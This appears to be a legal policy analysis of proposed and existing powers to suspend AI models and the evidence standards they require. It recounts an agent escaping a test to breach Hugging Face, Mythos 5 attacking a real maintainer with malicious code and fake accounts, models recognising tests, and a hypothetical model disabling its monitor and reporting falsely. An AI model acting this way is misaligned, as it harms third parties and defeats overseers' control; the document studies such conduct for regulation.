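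None of these orders rested on proof that an AI system was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers and users did not intend. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment", but he meant alignment with US interests. The worry about Fable was that it would do what the wrong people asked. Cruise's taxi misread the crash and then carried out a manoeuvre its engineers had programmed. The Italian orders mostly concerned what companies did with people's data.

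## The evidence required by AI statutes and bills

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, members of Congress introduced two bills that would give the government emergency powers specific to AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend an AI model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

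Neither bill had become law by early December. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu wants his passed before this Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what the next Congress will do about AI. Trahan has since proposed changes to how the FRONTIER Act treats state laws but has not published new bill text, so this section describes the July version.

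The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

| Power | What the authority must find | Must an incident come first? | How long the order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | An imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view | No | Up to 45 days |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | The same risk, in a written finding | No | 90 days, renewable |
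| AI Kill Switch Act | That a "covered incident" has occurred | Yes | No end date |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A risk to health, safety or rights, and a breach of the Act | No | No end date, but other EU countries can object |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No | No end date |

### A catastrophic risk with no stated probability

The FRONTIER Act applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

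An incident meets the definition only if the model does one of three things: gives someone help beyond what is publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. A model that helped with 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each would fall outside the definition, although the losses would total $2 billion.

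The definition also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore could not use this exception by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, which was Anthropic's main defence in June. The developer could still argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available".

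The figures of 50 people and $1 billion measure severity. The bill gives no figure for probability, so "material" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words. This vagueness does little harm in a disclosure law, because a company that reads the definition too broadly only publishes more than required. It matters more in an emergency power, where the interpretation of "material" determines whether a product stays on the market.

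The wording on timing is looser still. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which apparently requires only the risk, not the harm, to be close at hand. A model that might help someone release a pathogen in five years arguably presents that risk today. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing, and after *Loper Bright* it would not have to defer to Commerce's reading. In pesticide law, the harm must be likely to occur before the hearing can finish. The emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not lead to a fuller proceeding that could set such a period, so the drafters would have to choose one.

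Section 8 does not require the Secretary to weigh what users would lose either. The bill contains a suitable test in its definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risks, taking account of the probability and size of both. But the bill assigns that test to the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model without disputing an assessor's conclusion that its benefits outweigh its risks.

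A company might cite *Love v. Thomas* to argue that a regulator neglected the losses a suspension would cause, but the argument would be weaker under the AI statutes and bills, because the pesticide statute in that case required EPA to balance risks and benefits.

A standard that leaves out both probability and benefits can fail to distinguish a foolish suspension from a plainly justified one. Suppose a court decides that a 1% chance of disaster is "material", and officials see a 30% probability that a model poses that risk and a 70% probability that it poses none. The overall probability of disaster is 0.3%. If the disaster would be $1 billion of property damage, the expected harm is $3 million, and suspending a popular model for 45 days could easily cost its users more. If it would be a pandemic that kills a million people, and the regulator values each death prevented at $10 million, the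 expected harm is $30 billion.

### Forty-five days on a preliminary determination

The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk and binds the company on receipt. Commerce must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. The order can be limited to particular users, uses or channels of access, or apply only while specified safeguards are missing. In June, Commerce could have used such an order to stop access through the jailbreak without cutting off foreign nationals as a group.

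The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of the request. Commerce must hand over all the information it relied on, and it has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The bill does not define adequate evidence. Courts would probably borrow the meaning the term has for government contractors and nuclear plants, which is close to probable cause. That would not settle whether Commerce could use tests it ran after issuing the order. Both Commerce and the company should be able to use later tests, because a month is long enough to test a model properly and the hearing would be of little use without the results.

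The bill also makes no exception for classified information at the hearing. This is fairer to the company than the ruling in the Ralls wind farm case, but it might lead Commerce to leave out its best evidence or to claim a secrecy privilege that the bill does not mention.

The order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the ruling, whichever comes first. A company that asks for a hearing on the first day gets a ruling by day 31, and the order ends by day 38 unless Commerce replaces it. A company that waits until day ten may not get a ruling until day 40. Companies therefore have a reason to ask early, although asking early gives them less time to prepare.

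To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a written finding that the risk exists, with the facts and main reasons. Commerce must also apply any methods it has published for assessing such risks and attach the results. If it has published none, it can skip the technical assessment, which gives it a poor incentive to develop the methods it ought to be developing.

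Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding based on current facts. The bill requires neither a hearing nor a higher standard of proof for the final order or its renewals. Suspensions of government contractors have a time limit, but a model could stay off the market for years when the only hearing on the evidence was for the first order, under the lowest standard. Limiting renewals to two, and requiring a full hearing and the preponderance standard for any longer suspension, would fix this.

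A dangerous model could also return to use because Commerce missed a deadline. If Commerce doesn't issue a final order in time, it can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

### What a judge could review

The company could challenge a provisional order in court only by claiming that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. To challenge it on any other ground, the company would have to wait for a final order and then sue in the federal district court in Washington. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no judge would decide whether the evidence had justified it.

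Nobody outside the department would have examined the evidence, since the Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses would conduct the hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen*, by contrast, a grand jury had already found probable cause. The short period and the size of the possible harm both help the government's case. Even so, requiring an independent judge to confirm the order within two weeks would cause little delay and make a constitutional challenge much harder to win.

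Courts would review a final order under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The bill also restricts stays more than usual, because the court may suspend a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A company could not get a stay by showing only that it is likely to win.

### Derived models and lifting an order

Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers every modified version of the suspended model, including versions that developers have compressed, trained further or merged with another model. It also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. This stops a company from changing a model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

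The suspension also covers models that nobody has assessed. A small model trained on a large one's answers may have learned its writing style but none of its knowledge of pathogens. Commerce would not have to show that the small model is dangerous, and the developer would have to ask for an exemption. This is reasonable for a lightly modified copy, which probably shares the original's abilities, but less so for a model a tenth the size.

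The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. If the developer had already published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), strangers who had downloaded them could generally keep using them.

The rules for ending an order are the best part of the bill. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets those criteria, or once the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a company's request. In June, Anthropic had neither a list of criteria nor a deadline for an answer.

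The bill would also make section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the events of June, but officials could avoid the limit by citing a different danger, such as espionage.

### Orders that must wait for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could use that ability only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

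- the system caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage by doing something its developer or operator did not intend;
- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

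Only the first requires harm. The others describe the behaviour of a misaligned AI, so this bill comes closer than the FRONTIER Act to making misalignment itself a ground for suspension.

Proving that an incident happened is usually easier than predicting one, as it was at Peach Bottom. But proving two of these incidents requires showing what an AI system intended. A log may show that a model left a file out of its report to a monitor, but it is much harder to show that the model was hiding the file rather than making a mistake. The NRC staff who accused Joseph Shea had similar trouble proving what he knew. A drafter could avoid the problem by describing only the behaviour, such as a false report to a monitor about an action the system had taken.

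Because this bill relies on past events, Homeland Security could do nothing under it until something had gone wrong, even if tests showed that a model would help anyone make a nerve agent. The bill is inconsistent. When writing rules for companies, the Secretary must consider requiring them to be able to respond to "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary's own power to issue orders does not extend to credible risks.

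The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding that an incident occurred. The response must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, and could range from blocking a single account to a full shutdown. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company has no right to a hearing on the order or to see the evidence, but it can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order has no end date, and the bill contains no test for lifting it.

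### The escape of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during an internal test that prompts models to find and exploit security flaws. Broadband Breakfast reported that the test used an unreleased OpenAI model.

The text of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, eight days before this breach was disclosed, although news reports such as *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to it. The bill might not cover the breach, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test.

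Homeland Security would have a good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its test qualifies even if the controls failed. A court would have to settle the question while the order was in force.

The fact that the model was unreleased is a smaller obstacle. The bill defines covered technology by the cost of computing alone, although Broadband Breakfast describes the covered systems as those that companies offer to others. A company is covered only if it offers such technology to others, and OpenAI does.

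Excluding tests makes sense because developers, like reactor owners in 1979, have less reason to look for dangers if finding one can lead to a shutdown. The exclusion only needs to protect behaviour that stays inside the test, so it could end when a system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part.

The FRONTIER Act would have applied more easily, because it covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and has no exclusion for tests. Its listed incidents include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model escaping its developer's control. The difficulty would have been showing the scale of the possible harm. The breach was strong evidence that OpenAI's containment could fail, since sound containment should almost never allow such an escape. It was much weaker evidence that the next failure could injure more than 50 people or destroy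 $1 billion of property. Commerce would have needed more evidence of that, such as test results showing that the model could disable a hospital network or a power grid.

OpenAI might also have replied that it had stopped the test, so no risk was "present or impending". EPA suspended DCPA despite a similar halt by its manufacturer. Commerce could have responded with a narrow order that banned only this kind of test until OpenAI improved its isolation. Such an order would have burdened the company little, so under the threshold formula it would have required only a small probability of harm.

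Neither bill would have prevented the escape unless officials had already known about the test and its weaknesses. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. A fixed rule on isolation would work like the NRC's technical specifications, since a developer that broke it would have to stop the test without any debate about probabilities.

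### Articles 79 and 93 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, separately from the general-purpose models underneath many of them.

Under Article 79, a national authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, where a risk counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended or foreseeable use. If the system breaks the rules, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The authority restricts or withdraws the system itself only if the company fails to do so. Other EU countries and the Commission then normally have three months to object.

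This is slow for an emergency, and it requires a breach as well as a danger. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so for now there are fewer rules to breach. For serious risks, authorities can still use the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it requires them to assess both the hazard and its likelihood.

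Under Article 93, which covers general-purpose models, the Commission acts alone. If its evaluation of a model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

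As drafted, Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only when the Commission asks for better safeguards. For a recall, it requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The EU's courts would probably not let the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to ask for better safeguards, because measures must be proportionate. They might well apply a test like the one in *Artegodan*, which requires solid evidence that raises serious doubts about safety. A company ordered to withdraw a model would have a strong argument that the Commission must meet at least that standard.

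The Act would have been little help with the July escape, because it generally does not cover research and testing on a model before the model reaches the market, and an authority cannot withdraw an unreleased model.

### Waiting periods and bans

Other proposals would reduce the need to prove danger case by case. In Britain, an amendment proposed in May 2026 would create a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, but an official would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Dario Amodei, 2026) proposed a broader law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

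The waiting period resembles the 30 days that a drug company must wait before starting a trial. Officials need no evidence of danger to impose it, and they can use the time to look for it. Blocking a training run is harder to justify with evidence, because the model does not exist yet. Officials would have to reason from earlier models and the developer's plans.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The objection has some force, because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand delays that might ruin a smaller rival, and rules based on the tests it already runs would favour it. The objection is weaker against the power to block training, which would fall mainly on companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. A separate danger is that a company might supply the evidence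 for using the emergency powers against a competitor. Officials could guard against this by repeating the tests themselves before relying on them.

A ban requires the least evidence about individual systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The government would not have to prove that a particular system was likely to hurt anyone, only that it fell within the definition. Under the threshold formula, this makes sense if nearly everything in the category is dangerous enough to stop, because examining each case would then cause delay and change few results.

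A dispute over whether a model meets the definition of a precursor trait could stall a case, as a dispute over the meaning of "consumer product" did in the aluminium wiring case. Reason's article on the bill, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), objects in its headline that the ban would cover systems already in use.

Bans are easiest to enforce when anyone can see what the product does. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and an authority can usually prove its case by trying the app. The Act's ban on manipulative AI is harder to enforce because the authority again has to prove likely harm, in this case that the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

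## Applying the standards to a suspect AI system

Anyone drafting a power to suspend AI systems can copy a test from the older laws. European law has two tests, one for ordinary reviews and one for emergency measures.

| Test | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who supplies the evidence | Do lost benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency pesticide suspension | A substantial likelihood of serious harm within three or four months | None stated; courts ask only whether EPA acted arbitrarily | EPA first, then the company, which has the burden of persuasion | Yes, in a rough balance |
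| Clinical hold | An unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to assess the risk | None stated; credible preliminary evidence may be enough | Mainly the company, in its application | Not expressly |
| US consumer products, section 12 | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | Preponderance of the evidence at trial | The government, before a judge | Only as part of whether the risk is unreasonable |
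| Immediate nuclear order | A need to act at once for public health, safety or interest, or a wilful violation | Adequate evidence | The company must first challenge the order with evidence; NRC staff have the burden of persuasion | The rule does not require it |
| EU review of an approved product | Reasonable doubt that the product still meets the approval criteria | Solid and convincing evidence for the doubt | The authority first, then the company | Yes, because the measure must be proportionate |
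| EU emergency measure on a modified crop | Urgency, and a clear and serious risk | New and reliable scientific data | The authority | Yes, because the measure must be proportionate |

Most of these tests suit dangers that a toxicologist or an engineer can measure. Misalignment in an AI model is much harder to measure. Two documents from October 2026 illustrate the difficulty: a British government study of an attack by Claude Mythos 5, and an outside review of Anthropic's argument that its models were safe.

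### An attack during a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

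During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this was an ordinary mistake, clearer information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 included, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

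The model's answers were much better than its conduct. Once the researchers had added about four clarifications, the model more often than not answered, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. An inspector who only questioned the model would therefore have been reassured.

Anthropic made a similar mistake about incidents in which its own models had broken into real systems during other tests. In July it described these as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the internet was simulated. After rerunning the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. A tribunal should be equally careful with a model's explanation of its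 own conduct, whether the explanation helps the company or the regulator.

### Test results without a dose

EPA could compare the dose of DCPA that affected fetal rats with the dose a farmworker would absorb. AI testers have no comparable way to relate test results to real-world exposure. Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic built its own replica of one of its incidents and counted severely harmful actions.

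| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's exercises | Took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's replica |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests, but for the two newer models, Anthropic's rates are 30 and 100 times AISI's. Both sets of rates may be right, because the testers counted different actions in different settings. A regulator can therefore trust a ranking that holds across several tests more than any single rate. The regulator cannot infer from either set of rates how often a model would do harm in a bank or a hospital.

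The newer models may also have done better because they recognised the test. In only 2% of AISI's runs did Mythos 5 write that it might be in a test of its alignment, while Anthropic's later models wrote this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models were better aligned or better at spotting tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tools were returning invented results. It might act differently if the results were real.

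A clean test result can be almost worthless as evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 60% of the tests it does not recognise and never in those it does, while a safe model misbehaves in 3% of all tests. If the misaligned model never recognises a test, one clean result lowers a 10% probability of misalignment to about 4%. If it recognises 90% of tests, the same result lowers the probability only to 9.7%. Testers should therefore report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, as well as how it behaved.

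### Few past cases

Before anyone inspected the Davis-Besse reactor, the NRC knew that all six similar reactors had cracked nozzles. Nobody has a comparable record of which AI models turned out to be misaligned, so the starting probability that a new model is misaligned is mostly a matter of judgement.

A record of public use without a major incident is weaker evidence against misalignment than it seems. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) relied partly on such a record in its earlier review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had been in public use for weeks. The strength of this evidence depends on how soon a misaligned model would do something people noticed. If a misaligned model had an 80% chance of getting through those weeks without a major incident, the record would lower a 1% probability of misalignment only to about 0.8%.

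### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment affecting their conduct in general, and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

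METR could consistently hold both views, as the dissenting NRC staff did at Davis-Besse, but they would lead to different results under different laws. An official who had to show a substantial likelihood of serious harm could not use this review to suspend a model, while one who could act because there was too little information to assess the risk would have a respectable case. METR's reassuring conclusion may also go out of date quickly, because it depends on the model's limited abilities and the next model will probably have greater ones.

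METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic used its right to redact much more heavily in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. That is an ordinary commercial reason, but a tribunal cannot weigh evidence it is not allowed to see, so a suspension law would need to give the regulator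 and the reviewing judge confidential access.

Letting outsiders see records can also reveal evidence that the developer missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Later, while assembling records for METR, it noticed that it had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

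Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, doubts that outside reviewers can yet "verify" much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge it. Publishing the evidence would also help a tribunal, but the tribunal would still need a rule for which side loses when the experts disagree.

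### An invented case

Suppose hospitals use an AI model to check and order prescriptions, and payment companies use it to approve transfers. Officials initially estimate a 1% probability that the model is dangerously misaligned. A government laboratory then tests it in a simulated payment system, where it switches off a program that monitors it and reports that the program is still running. The testers see no sign that it recognised the test. They estimate that 60% of dangerously misaligned models would do this, as would 3% of other models, which might do it because the monitor was getting in the way of the task, for instance.

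The finding is 20 times more likely if the model is misaligned than if it is not. It therefore raises the odds of misalignment from 1:99 to 20:99, which is an increase in probability from 1% to about 17%.

If the model is misaligned, a four-month suspension would prevent $40 billion of harm: $25 billion from fraudulent or failed payments and $15 billion from deaths and injuries in hospitals. The cost of suspending it depends on how much its users rely on it.

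| When the finding arrives | Cost of suspending | Threshold probability | Result at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after release, while the old systems still work | $0.5 billion | About 1% | Suspend |
| A year later, when users would have to hire staff and rebuild systems | $3 billion | 7.5% | Suspend |
| Three years later, when few users have a working alternative | $12 billion | 30% | Leave in use |

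The evidence is the same in every row. A regulator who waits for a stronger case may therefore find that the case it needs has grown stronger too. (In practice the possible harm would also grow as more people used the model, so the threshold would rise only if the cost grew faster.)

Both the 1% starting probability and the 60-to-3 ratio are guesses, and a company would attack them. If suspension costs $3 billion, the finding justifies it when the starting probability is above about 0.4%; at $12 billion, the starting probability must be above about 2%. If safe models would also switch off the monitor in 12% of tests, the likelihood ratio falls to 5 and the probability to about 5%, which is enough to justify suspension only soon after release. The quickest way to improve the case would be to run the same test on several models that have been in use for years without trouble.

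### What each test would allow

None of the older laws covers such a model. The next table shows the likely result if a legislature copied each law's test into a law on AI.

| Test | Cost of $0.5 billion | Cost of $3 billion | Cost of $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide | Probably allows suspension | Probably allows suspension | Probably does not |
| Clinical hold | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
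| Consumer product | Probably does not | Probably does not | Probably does not |
| Nuclear | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| EU review | Allows it | Allows it | Allows a narrower order |
| EU emergency measure | Probably does not | Probably does not | Probably does not |

The standards give different results partly because the pesticide test requires officials to weigh costs. Under the nuclear rule and the clinical hold, officials may suspend the model even though the order would cost $12 billion and avoid only $6.7 billion of harm on average. They would not have to suspend it, and sensible officials might decline.

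The tests also differ in what the evidence must establish. In the cable-car example, the danger was a matter of chance, which engineers could measure. The AI model either is or is not dangerously misaligned, and the 17% reflects officials' uncertainty about which is true. A judge who must decide whether the model is more likely than not to be dangerous has to say no, since there is an 83% chance that it is safe.

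The government could argue under the consumer-product test that a 17% chance of disaster is itself an unreasonable risk, and that it has proved this chance by a preponderance of the evidence. The argument is reasonable, but the statute refers to a risk the product presents, and the company would reply that a safe model presents none. The test covers only deaths, illness and injuries, so the $25 billion of payment losses would not count.

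Under the nuclear test, officials could avoid this argument. They would have to show only that the model switched off its monitor and gave a false report, which they could prove almost beyond dispute from the laboratory's logs. If the company's safety case depended on that monitor, part of it would have failed, as happened when the NRC learned that operators were asleep at Peach Bottom. But if the law required adequate evidence that the model was *misaligned*, 17% might be too little even for this low standard.

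European reviewers would need only reasonable doubt about whether the model still met the approval criteria, and a solid finding that leaves a 17% chance of disaster surely raises that doubt. The emergency test for modified crops requires a "clear" danger, which one laboratory result that leaves the model probably safe would be unlikely to show.

The outcome under the pesticide test depends largely on how a court reads "substantial". A court that took it to mean "probable" would reject the order regardless of the stakes, but one that followed the statute's focus on risk could accept a 17% likelihood when they are this high.

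### A narrower order

If a full suspension would cost $12 billion, officials should consider suspending only some uses. Suppose having people approve payments again would cost $2 billion, and taking the model out of hospitals would cost $10 billion. An order limited to payments would avoid $25 billion of harm if the model is misaligned, so it requires a probability of misalignment of at least 8%, and the evidence is strong enough to meet that threshold. Extending the order to hospitals would cost another $10 billion and avoid another $15 billion of harm, so it would require a probability of at least 67%.

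The real evidence about Mythos 5 also supports a narrow order. UK AISI had tested the model with open internet access and no hacking safeguards. It noted that the tested configurations were not commercially available and that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Its study covers only hacking exercises, and the researchers do not claim that the results carry over to other work. This evidence strongly supports banning anyone from running the model in that configuration, but only weakly supports withdrawing it from every user. The narrow order would impose little burden, since AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard.

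Officials should check, however, that any safeguard they rely on works when the model has a plausible excuse for its behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the worst of the company's own incidents, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

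### The clinical hold before release

The clinical hold best suits a model that the public does not yet use. The developer has most of the evidence and would lose money by withholding it. Few people would depend on the model yet, and officials would not have to prove that it is misaligned, which nobody yet knows how to measure.

The risk of false alarms is the main difficulty. If METR is right that even a long risk report cannot confidently rule out misalignment, officials could say they have too little information about every new model. A hold would then amount to a ban, and patients or businesses that a safe model would have helped would lose that help without knowing it.

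FDA's rule mostly solves this problem because it limits this ground to information that every application must include. An AI law could likewise list what developers must supply, such as outside test results, how often the model recognised that it was being tested, training records and known incidents. A developer that had supplied everything on the list could release the model unless officials had specific evidence of danger. Some misaligned models would still be released, as they would under any other test officials could apply at this stage.

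The information ground is poorly suited to a model that hospitals already rely on. In that case, it should justify a suspension order only for the days or weeks needed to run a particular test.

### Reasonable doubt

A European-style review would give officials more room once a model is in use, and it suits a field where the science is unsettled.

A company could fairly object that there are reasonable doubts about every advanced model. Cotra finds that no company's public safety claims adequately cover the important questions about losing control of AI. If such doubts were enough to justify a suspension, officials could suspend any advanced model they chose.

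In *Artegodan*, the court required new data to support doubts about a product. This suggests that a general lack of knowledge about AI would not be enough, but a test in which a model switched off its monitor would count. The European test also depends on written approval criteria, and without such criteria for AI models, reviewers would have nothing to compare the evidence with.

The emergency test for genetically modified maize is too strict to copy for AI systems. The court in *Fidenato* accepted such a strict test partly because the maize had already passed a full safety assessment. An AI model released without such an assessment should not get the same protection from suspension.

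### Balancing costs when people depend on the model

For a widely used model, the pesticide test is the best starting point because it makes officials consider the people who would lose the service. But proof may arrive too late, as the slow DCPA case showed. Tracing every hospital system that depends on an AI model might be even harder than studying growers' losses.

The test also covers too short a period. A misaligned model might do nothing harmful until next year, when its users have given it more control and it could be much harder to remove. An AI law could also count later harm if waiting would leave officials unable to prevent it. This would loosen the meaning of "imminent", so officials should have to explain why acting later would be impossible or far more expensive.

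Legislators can make the benefits quicker to assess by requiring hospitals and payment companies to tell the regulator how they use such models and to maintain a working fallback. Officials would then have the evidence before an emergency. The fallback would also keep the cost of suspension closer to $3 billion than to $12 billion in the invented case, so weaker evidence would be enough to justify suspension.

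### Asking a judge first

The consumer-product test gives companies the most protection against an official with a grudge, but it would often stop a misaligned model too late. Misalignment may be hard to prove by a preponderance of the evidence until the model has hurt somebody.

The delay from involving a judge is a smaller problem than the standard of proof. If the $40 billion of harm is spread evenly over four months and the probability of misalignment is 17%, a week's wait costs about $0.4 billion on average. The wait is worthwhile if it gives the judge at least a 13% chance of stopping a mistaken suspension that would cost $3 billion, or about an 80% chance of stopping one that would cost $0.5 billion. A legislature could therefore let officials act alone soon after a model's release, under a lower standard than preponderance, and require a judge's approval once many people depend on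 the model.

### Proving what the model did

The nuclear standard works well for AI if the trigger is conduct that officials can observe. Adequate evidence that a model gave a false report to a monitor is easy to define and quick to check. The FRONTIER Act uses the same standard for a prediction of catastrophe, which is much harder to support with a few test results. Officials should also have to weigh the losses the order would cause, which the nuclear rule does not require.

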